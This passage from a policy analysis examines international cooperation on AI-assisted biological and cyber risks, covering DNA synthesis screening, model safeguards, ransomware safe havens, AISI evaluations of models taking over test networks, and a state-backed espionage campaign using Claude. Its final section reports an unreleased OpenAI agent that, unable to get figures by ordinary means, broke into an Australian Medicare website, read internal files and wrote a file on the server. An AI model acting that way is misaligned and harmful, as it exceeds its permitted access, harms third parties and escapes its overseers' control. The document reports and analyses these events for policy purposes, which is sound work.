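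Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that beginners needed to watch someone do the work. RAND and the research group SecureBio later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, newer models may help novices more, because developers can correct errors more easily than they can teach manual skill.

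The researchers gave the trial's participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI and no specialised biological software, limits a real attacker might not face. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

There is no comparable trial of 2026 models, so evidence about them comes mainly from developers' reports on their own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Skilled researchers are also getting more from AI. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from August 2026 in which AI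 designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Neither Anthropic's tests nor this study shows what a beginner could do with AI.

A government can therefore reasonably believe that AI gave novices only modest help in 2025. It has less reason to assume the same about current models or trained users. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether better evidence will arrive in time to change course. A government that waits for a trial of the latest model will wait indefinitely, because newer models come out before the results do. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time they published it the following February.

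### Who gains from preventing a pandemic

In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so foreign governments had little to fear from that attack, but a contagious agent puts every country at risk. COVID-19 cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. Even a government that wanted to hurt a rival would have trouble keeping an epidemic away from its own people.

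Even when countries share a danger, preventing it isn't necessarily worth the cost to each of them. Suppose a state had to spend $2 million a year to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and this lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic that would cost the world $10 trillion by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. The world would avoid an average of $100 million in losses a year, but the state's own gain would depend on how much of the loss it would bear.

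| Share of the world's loss that the state would bear | Its yearly gain from its own screening | Result after paying $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 million | $18 million |
| 5% | $5 million | $3 million |
| 2% | $2 million | 0 |
| 0.5% | $0.5 million | −$1.5 million |

A state that would bear 0.5% of the loss does better by not screening, although $2 million of screening would give the world protection worth 50 times as much. If 100 states each spent $2 million and achieved the same reduction, the yearly chance of a pandemic would fall by 0.1 percentage points, which would be worth $50 million a year to this state. The state is a free-rider because it wants general screening but would still save $1.5 million by being the exception.

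That calculation assumes that each state's screening adds the same amount of protection. Suppose instead that attackers always find a state that doesn't screen. If the other 99 states already screened their orders, the last one would gain the whole $50 million benefit by spending $2 million, so it would want to join. If two states weren't screening, they would have an assurance problem, because neither would gain anything by screening unless the other did too. Since attackers sometimes find the weakest state and sometimes don't, a small state's benefit from screening should grow as others adopt it, but might still not exceed the cost.

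The result also depends on an invented probability. If screening were ten times as effective, the small state would gain $5 million a year from its own effort and should pay even without an agreement. Nobody can measure such small changes in the chance of a rare event, so two honest finance ministries could reach opposite conclusions. Measuring the loss in money understates what poor countries have at stake. A country with 2% of the world's people might bear 0.5% of the economic damage and a much larger share of the deaths.

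The calculation may look better for a rich country. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that each £1 Britain spends on screening averts £3.50 in losses. If those losses are mostly British, Britain has reason to screen regardless of what other countries do. But officials can neglect even a measure that pays for itself, as they did before the Ebola epidemic of 2014.

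### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from manufacturers. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking the US Congress to make screening compulsory. They and the scientists who signed with them often disagree about AI policy, but screening places little burden on AI developers.

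Much of the DNA synthesis industry already screens orders voluntarily, but estimates of how much depend on whether they count sales or firms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit in Washington, says that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium hold about 80% of the world market, and infers that roughly one order in five goes unscreened. This assumes that firms outside the consortium do not screen and that its share of orders matches its share of sales. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both can be true, because a few large firms sell most of the DNA and some small ones may screen without advertising it.

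National rules leave large gaps.

| Place | Rule on screening | Who can lawfully go without it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A policy of November 2026, fully in force from October 2027, for buyers with federal life-science funding | Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Any firm, since the guidance is voluntary |
| European Union | The European Commission proposed binding rules in its Biotech Act of December 2025 | Any firm not covered by national law, until the EU adopts and applies the rules |
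| China | No national requirement to screen orders, though the Biosecurity Law contains general duties | Firms that do not volunteer |
| Many low- and middle-income countries | None specific to synthetic DNA | Firms that do not volunteer |

The US policy goes furthest in checking whether screening works. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal money must buy from certified suppliers, and that a government agency will test those suppliers' screening systems. Suppliers must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy extends to machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter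 of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, so the policy does not cover buyers doing that research.

The White House issued this policy 15 months after its own deadline. Free-riding is a poor explanation for the delay, because the United States would bear so much of the loss from a pandemic that it has reason to act alone. The synthesis companies can't simply be blamed either, since several have asked for a law covering every supplier. ChinaTalk suggests that biosecurity had slipped from the administration's attention. That explanation is closer to indifference than to free-riding, although the government had strong reason to care.

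The companies' request reveals an assurance problem inside the industry. Gammack, who heads a company that screens, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, while a competitor that skips it may win the business. Each responsible firm would willingly accept the cost if its rivals had to as well. Large firms may also have a less public-spirited motive, since a rule with high fixed costs would hurt smaller competitors. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, list such industry capture among the risks of regulation.

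ChinaTalk argues that screening cannot be much of a burden, because otherwise the largest firms would avoid it. But it could still burden small firms, which have fewer orders over which to spread the cost. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points out that there are several free programs for checking sequences. Checking customers takes more staff time, and a firm in a country without good business records may find it difficult however much it spends.

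China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, and two of its best-known firms, BGI and GenScript, have joined the voluntary consortium. China has one of the world's two largest economies, so it would bear a large share of the loss from a pandemic and should want screening even if other countries did nothing. Its government may have held off on requiring screening because it was waiting for the United States, or because it has not given the question much attention. If China adopts a mandate soon after the new American one takes effect, and its officials cite the American policy, an assurance problem becomes the better explanation. Continued inaction would suggest that the government gives screening low priority or is concerned for its biotechnology industry.

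Zakaria and colleagues find that governments in poorer countries often lack screening rules because they have not yet considered the issue, rather than because they oppose them. A government that has never discussed a danger has not decided to accept it, even if its inaction looks like indifference from outside. Such a state needs information before anyone can tell whether it is free-riding. It may also need staff, software and a procedure for reporting suspicious orders to the police.

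Foreign customers can give suppliers a reason to screen orders beyond protection against attacks. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening abroad, much as port rules spread standards for oil tankers. A firm that wants to sell to federally funded laboratories will have a commercial reason to meet the conditions. The incentive won't affect foreign firms that sell only in their own countries, and NTI notes that the policy doesn't require suppliers to screen their private customers, even if they also sell to federal grantees.

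Because screening is a weaker-link good, the careless providers matter most. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 goals for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. One goal is for more than 80% of companies to screen, which is much harder than covering 80% of the market. Another is for policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker cannot tell which providers are careless. However, governments cannot reassure one another about practices they keep hidden. They could exchange test results confidentially, but only with governments they trust.

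Screening software also needs regular updates. In October 2025, researchers reported a weakness in the programs that several companies used. The developers had distributed patches before the study appeared, but every provider has to install them. A country that passed its rules years ago may be poorly protected if nobody has paid for maintenance since.

### Safeguards on AI models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. The ChinaTalk article criticizes Anthropic's system for repeatedly diverting the writer to a weaker model while he was researching biosecurity. Once people download an open-weight model, its developer can no longer enforce these safeguards.

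Safeguards on AI models are close to a weakest-link good, because an attacker can choose the least guarded model that is good enough to help. Unlike with DNA screening, only a few governments need to act, because few countries have companies that can build such models. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones also matters, because governments can use it to prepare other defences.

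ChinaTalk reports that Chinese models match leading Western ones on tests of biological capabilities but have less effective safeguards, and that Chinese developers publish more of their models. China's government may see open-weight models as a way to gain influence abroad and promote growth at home. If so, it leaves them unrestricted because it benefits from them, and it would still refuse to restrict them if someone else paid for the safety tests. An American government that protects its own open-weight developers could be in the same position.

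DNA screening may be easier to agree on, because a country can use it to reduce the danger without giving up its open-weight models. Suppose model safeguards stop half of would-be attackers and screening stops 80% of those who remain, so that 10% get past both. That share rises to 20% if the safeguards fail entirely and to 50% if screening does. These invented percentages illustrate why a government that cannot control its models has more reason to control physical supplies.

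### Oversight of laboratories

Many virologists suspect that the influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it closely resembled a strain from the 1950s. Laboratory safety is partly an aggregate-effort good because each badly run laboratory adds to the chance of such accidents, and closing one helps even if others remain. Oversight against deliberate theft is closer to a weaker-link good, since a thief can look for the laboratory with the poorest security.

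Security has to cover staff as well as intruders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, though a scientific review later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove it. AI may lead more people to attempt laboratory work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI were more likely to start tasks but no more likely to finish the central ones.

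Governments have stronger domestic reasons to supervise laboratories than to screen DNA orders, because an escaped pathogen will usually infect people nearby first. Free-riding should therefore be less common in laboratory supervision than in DNA screening. Most wealthy countries license work with the most dangerous pathogens, but no treaty gives international inspectors the right to check how well they do it. When poor countries still lack the controls that Security Council Resolution 1540 requires, the usual reason is probably a shortage of inspectors and money. If a government inspects its laboratories competently but keeps foreigners out, secrecy is a better explanation than lack of capacity.

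### A weapons treaty without inspectors

Secrecy has also limited the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. The convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and requires them to prevent such activity on their territory. Nearly 190 states have joined, but the convention has no inspectors. Members agreed in the 1980s to exchange yearly reports on relevant laboratories and outbreaks, though in most years since, fewer than half have submitted them.

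The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet government expected to gain from the weapons, not just to free-ride on other states' protection, so money or assurances probably wouldn't have changed its mind.

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. The United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and could expose biodefence work and company secrets. The first objection is an assurance problem that the proposed inspections would not have solved. The second is about harm to the United States, and would apply even if every other member were certain to comply. One could separate the two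 objections by offering inspections that protected commercial information. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the convention, which suggests that the United States now wants a way to detect cheats. Governments would still have to decide what data to give the system.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the convention's budget at $1.4 million a year, less than the average McDonald's restaurant spends. That averaged less than $8,000 per member, yet some members paid late, and the arrears at times put meetings at risk. No government free-rides to save so little money. The budget is small mainly because members have not agreed to give the convention's staff more to do, and a larger budget would not by itself give the staff the right to enter a laboratory.

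### Sharing vaccines and pathogens

In 2020 WHO and two international vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, started COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines jointly and distribute them among countries. They hoped to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half that number. By the time it closed two years later, the scheme had supplied nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories, many of which would otherwise have waited longer.

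Many rich governments gave money to COVAX while signing separate vaccine contracts for their own populations. In KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), a lawyer with the Third World Network, a group sympathetic to developing countries, says some bought enough to vaccinate their people several times over. Middle-income countries also put their own citizens first. India, where COVAX's largest supplier was based, held back vaccine exports in 2021 during a severe wave of infections.

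Free-riding doesn't explain this well, because a vaccine dose can be used only once and so is not a public good. Before trials had shown which vaccines worked, joint purchasing gave even rich countries some insurance against backing the wrong one. After the trials, a government with a contract for a successful vaccine gained more by keeping its place in the queue. It would have kept its place even if every other state had been certain to share, and covering its costs would not have changed that while doses were scarce. Of the five reasons, the one that applies here is that the government gained from the activity others wanted it to stop. Greater manufacturing capacity would weaken that motive more than another pledge of solidarity would.

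COVAX now affects whether countries will share pathogens. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left its hardest question, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex. The annex is meant to ensure that governments quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous outbreaks and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. Countries cannot begin ratifying the agreement until WHO's assembly adopts the annex.

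The original deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex was May 2026. Talks that ended on 13 November produced no final text, and the new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Observers disagree about how the negotiations are going. A specialist in Geneva told KBIA in September that the agreement was in limbo and the mood was sombre. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the Third World Network, Ramakrishnan described the same round of talks as calm, with positions converging. Some delegations told him there was no reason to rush. Delegations were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part.

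Wealthier countries mainly want scientists to get data quickly and with few conditions. They point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus and vaccine developers could start work at once. Lower-income countries want firm guarantees that they will receive the resulting products. Some propose a closed database whose users would have to register and sign contracts with WHO. These contracts could oblige them to supply products at reduced cost. Reporting an outbreak may also harm the country that reports it. After scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned flights from the region.

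Both sides accept the obligations in principle, but each hesitates because it doubts the other will meet them. This is mostly an assurance problem, though a government holding out for cheaper vaccines would say much the same thing. Experience with influenza is encouraging. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007, fearing that its people could not afford the resulting vaccines. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a framework under which countries share influenza samples and manufacturers sign contracts to supply some of their products. The better test for other pathogens would be to offer binding contracts for one disease and see whether the reluctant countries start sharing samples.

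The US withdrawal from WHO makes the guarantees harder to give. President Trump ordered it in January 2025, complaining that WHO had mishandled COVID-19 and that the United States paid far more than its share. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US government's account in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), published by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. Lower-income states now have less reason to expect the United States to hold its vaccine manufacturers to a WHO agreement.

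The United States in effect complained that other WHO members were free-riding, as the theory of alliances predicts when one member is much larger. By leaving, it may have become a free-rider itself, since it can still benefit when WHO helps contain an outbreak abroad. Its officials could reply that WHO provides little of value, but their spending would be better evidence of whether the country is free-riding. If the United States pays for equivalent disease surveillance through agreements with individual countries, it objects to WHO as an institution. If it lets that work lapse and relies on data others collect, it is free-riding. Given its new policy on DNA orders, it is unlikely to be completely indifferent to biological risk.

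### A middle-income state with a DNA company

A hypothetical middle-income state has one DNA synthesis firm and no developer of frontier models. It would bear 0.5% of the loss from a pandemic, and screening the firm's orders would cost it $2 million a year, as in the earlier example. It has signed the Biological Weapons Convention, has no rule on synthetic DNA and says little about either subject at international meetings.

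The government probably hasn't considered screening, so its silence is weak evidence of free-riding. Once its officials understood the danger, they would want universal screening, because the state would gain $50 million a year if 100 countries took part. They could also introduce screening within a year or two, with free software and some help in checking customers. But if the other countries were certain to screen, the state would save $1.5 million a year by not requiring its own firm to do so, unless attackers were likely to seek that firm out. It would then be free-riding, though persuading it to screen would cost little.

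Its exports could change the result. Suppose the firm earns $3 million a year from laboratories with US federal funding and would lose those customers if it failed to qualify as a supplier. The country would then gain $3.5 million a year from screening at a cost of $2 million. Selling screening services could be a further motive. The Hindustan Times article on biosecurity argues that India could sell affordable screening to laboratories at home and in other developing countries, as it has done with digital identity and payments. A smaller state could buy such a service more easily than it could build its own.

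The firm will most likely screen its American customers' orders while the government delays a law covering everyone else. Donors could probably secure that law by paying for customer checks and police training, which would cost far less than the $100 million a year the world would gain. They should make the money depend on results in unannounced tests, because a government that wanted only the export certificate would have little reason to enforce the law at home.

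The same state may behave differently on other measures. It has no frontier model to restrain, so its absence from talks on model safeguards does little harm. It has good reason to inspect its own laboratories and may lack only trained inspectors. It may refuse to sign an agreement on sharing pathogens until it is guaranteed vaccines, because it had to wait for them in 2021. The first useful evidence about its position on screening will come in October 2027, when the US policy takes full effect. If the firm stands to lose valuable customers and still fails to qualify, the obstacle is more likely to be a lack of capacity than a wish to save $2 million.

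## Judging cooperation against AI-assisted cyberattacks

A government that lets a dangerous pathogen spread abroad will probably see it arrive at home, but one that lets criminals break into foreign computers may never suffer an attack, because the criminals can choose their victims and have good reason not to provoke the police who could arrest them. Some governments know who the attackers are and have decided to leave them alone.

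### When most of the victims are abroad

Suppose a criminal group breaks into company networks and demands money to restore them. Finding and prosecuting its members would cost the government of the country where they live 5 units. Doing so would save that country's citizens 1 unit and foreigners 100. The world would gain 96, but the government would lose 4, so it will act only if outside pressure is worth more than 4 to it. The pressure can be rewards or penalties, and the government will discount both for uncertainty. A penalty of 8 that it thinks has a 50% chance of being imposed counts as only 4, which isn't enough.

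This government does not count foreigners' losses, so even if AI helped the group do three times as much damage abroad, the government would still need more than 4 to change its mind.

This is not free-riding, because the group lives in one country, that country's own effort decides the outcome, and its government still prefers not to act. If foreign donors paid the 5, the government would gain 1 by acting, which makes it indifferent. Small changes to the example lead to different diagnoses.

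| Situation | Government's result from policing the group | Result if others pay the 5 | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group mostly spares local people | −4 | 1 | Indifference |
| The group also damages a rival, which the government values at 3 | −7 | −2 | Gain from a rival's loss |
| The group robs local people too, and policing would save them 8 | 3 | 8 | None, since the government should act unaided |
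| The same, but the police cannot trace the group | It cannot act | 8, if trained investigators come with the money | Lack of capacity |

In the first row, the government tolerates the attackers, which means it knows about them and leaves them alone. In the second, it may also sponsor them by paying them, directing them or choosing their targets. Paying the government can end its toleration, but once it has been paid for arresting one group, it has less reason to stop the next from forming.

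Putting pressure on a state that tolerates cybercriminals is a public good. Suppose the loss of 100 falls on 50 countries, at 2 each, and any country that applied enough pressure alone would lose 3 through reduced trade and diplomatic trouble. Each would be 1 worse off if it acted, so each would leave the job to the others. A large country that bore 30 of the losses would act alone, and the free-riders would be the smaller victims rather than the state that hosts the criminals.

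Two countries could strike a bargain if each had criminals attacking the other. If both policed their own groups, each would net 96, and either could threaten to stop policing. But a country whose criminals don't attack the host state cannot make that threat.

### Safe havens for ransomware

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Russia is the best-documented safe haven for ransomware groups, meaning that its government does not stop them from attacking other countries. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that about 74% of the ransom money paid in 2021 went to groups with probable links to Russia. Several groups wrote their software to skip computers set to Russian or the languages of certain neighbouring countries. Their victims included Ireland's health service in 2021 and the government of Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency in May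 2022.

The Russian government could have stopped some of these groups. In May 2021 an attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in the eastern United States, and President Biden raised ransomware with President Putin the following month. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of REvil, a group that had attacked American companies, and announced that it had acted at American request. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation ended. In 2025 a Russian court convicted several of the men and released them because they had already served their time. The timing suggests that Russian officials saw the arrests as something to trade, although the security service may also have needed the seven months between the presidents' discussion and the arrests to build a case.

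Governments sometimes sponsor the hackers they tolerate. The US Treasury said in 2019 that the leader of Evil Corp, a Russian group that had stolen more than $100 million, was also working for the Russian security service. North Korea is a clearer case of sponsorship. The FBI says North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. A government that earns this much from hacking would not stop in return for police funding.

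In parts of Myanmar, by contrast, the national government could not have closed the compounds where gangs run online scams, because armed groups controlled the territory. Many of the victims were Chinese. After China put pressure on the armed groups in 2023, they and the authorities handed over about 41,000 suspects. But one country's successful pressure can leave others worse off. A commission that advises the US Congress later reported that the gangs had responded by targeting Americans and other foreigners, much as Sandler found that terrorists switch targets.

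Attackers do not always control whom they hit. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, spread by itself and infected computers at Russia's interior ministry. It exploited a flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept for its own use until someone leaked it. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many operators had not installed it.

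NotPetya followed in June 2017. The United States, Britain and other governments concluded that the Russian military had built it to damage Ukraine, but Russia denied this. The malware spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Software that spreads by itself can also do damage in the country that hosts the people who wrote it, which gives that country's government a reason to police them. If this spillover raised the domestic benefit of policing from 1 to 6, the government in the example would act without any pressure. But Russia did not close its safe haven after NotPetya harmed Russian victims. A state that sponsors attacks may accept some damage at home.

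### What AI adds

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and publishes much of the best evidence on them. In some tests, a model tries to solve separate problems that range from beginner to expert level. In others, it tries to take over a simulated computer network without human help. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

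In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up in a field where performance was already improving quickly. It solved 73% of the expert problems and was the first model to take over the whole 32-step network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A month later a newer version succeeded in six of ten. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version also completed a second, previously unsolved network in three of ten attempts.

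In November 2025 the institute estimated that these capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend, though this may have been a one-off jump. The test networks had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are a better guide to the danger for a small hospital than for a bank with a good security team.

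Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are closed models, which run only on computers their developers control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with the leading Chinese open-weight ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the separate problems as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI estimates from such comparisons that the leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than problems.

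The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attempted attack on a network cost about $85 with either of two leading closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

If the lag between open-weight and closed models stayed the same, an open-weight model would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict this, because they cover a period before the latest jump in capabilities. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, outperformed earlier open-weight models. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly less capable than the newest closed models. The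 Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model still helped with attacks without refusing.

Real attackers were using closed models before these tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, although some of the passwords it listed as found did not work. China denied involvement, and some security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to check its account.

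Anthropic, which ran the model on its own servers, closed the accounts and warned the victims. No developer could have done that if the group had used an open-weight model.

AI could also change which countries cyberattacks hit and which they come from. If attacks become cheap enough, criminals may go after small firms in poor countries that they used to ignore. More governments would then have victims of their own, and fewer would be indifferent. People with little skill may also start attacking from countries whose police have never handled such a case, which would increase the number of states that lack the capacity to investigate. Neither effect is established yet.

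### Early access as a club good

A defender who learns of a flaw before attackers do has time to repair it. For this reason, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, who may use the model only for defence. Anyone can install the repairs they make to widely used software, which makes those repairs a public good, but access to the model is a club good because outsiders cannot use it to search their own systems.

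The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes who had access to the model in April 2026. Anthropic had given access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations that it did not name. Britain had access through AISI, and a minister said the government had already acted on the results. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that POLITICO contacted, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The German agency's head called the future availability of such tools a question of national and European security and sovereignty.

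Most of the excluded governments sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model. French ministers demanded access for European banks and companies, and the European Commission sent officials to San Francisco, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic was apparently willing to admit more members, but White House officials rejected its plan to add several dozen, citing security concerns.

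In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two sides negotiated terms for months, while the White House restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models and later eased the restrictions. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, though not the newer Mythos 5.1. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 either, according to an unnamed source. So even a body that got access early, as AISI did, cannot count on getting later models. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA has also been testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which makes the agency less dependent on one company.

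Australia's government told its agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should first correct long-neglected weaknesses, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Australia and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have also published joint advice on AI-driven attacks. Its recommendations, listed by Cyber Daily, include faster patching and dealing with outdated systems. The partners lose nothing when other countries follow the advice, so they have no reason to keep it to themselves.

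The disputes over Mythos were about security and terms of use, not about whether European governments were doing enough against cybercrime. The United States could still use access to the model to reward states that prosecute attackers. This would work best with friendly states that have weak police forces, and worst with states that tolerate attackers, because officials there might pass the model to the groups they protect. Excluding a state also puts members at risk, because attackers can use an unrepaired network in one country to reach networks in others.

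What outsiders lose depends on the software they use. They still get fixes to Windows, but no member of Project Glasswing is likely to search for flaws in an old website that one foreign agency built for itself. An AI agent broke into an Australian government system through a website of this kind.

### The Medicare intrusion

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of its public products. The model was asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the Australian state of Victoria. When it could not get the figures by ordinary means, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

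In this incident, an American company made a mistake and a foreign government had to deal with the consequences, which is the problem of cross-border AI risk on a small scale. It was not misuse, because nobody told the agent to attack anything. It also fell far short of a catastrophic loss of control, since people could stop the agent and repair the website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what followed, using emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The dates below are those in Australia.

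| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare website |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion, during a review of past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform Australia's cyber intelligence agency and take the website offline |
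| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the intrusion |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from an official review |

Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days before OpenAI discovered the intrusion and another 30 before it told Australia. The Australian government then took nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI accounted for most of the delay, but the receiving agency would have saved several days by checking its inbox more often and passing the warning on sooner.

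Australia could not rely on finding the intrusion itself. Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government also could not quickly establish how far the problem went. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contacts with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved settings and survey statistics, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*.

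The law was not much help. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged they could decide for themselves whether to notify Australia. Some Australian specialists wanted prosecutors to charge OpenAI, but Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) explains that prosecutors would have to prove intent, and that an AI agent is not a legal person. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

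Australia had some ways to put pressure on OpenAI. It could take the website offline and investigate without anyone's permission, and it could embarrass the company in public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the hearing but sent Kwon from the United States. The government could also set conditions for doing business in Australia. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require AI companies to report incidents quickly and allow independent tests of their models. A new regulator would impose penalties. The official review also suggested exploring a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the review recommends only that the government consider the reporting duty and the new offence.

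These measures would make a company bear some of the damage it causes abroad, as outside pressure makes the government do in the 5, 1 and 100 example. Australia can credibly threaten to impose them because AI companies want Australian customers and sites for data centres. But Australia also wants the companies' investment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and may soften the bill to get it. A poorer country with a small market could make the same demands with less effect.

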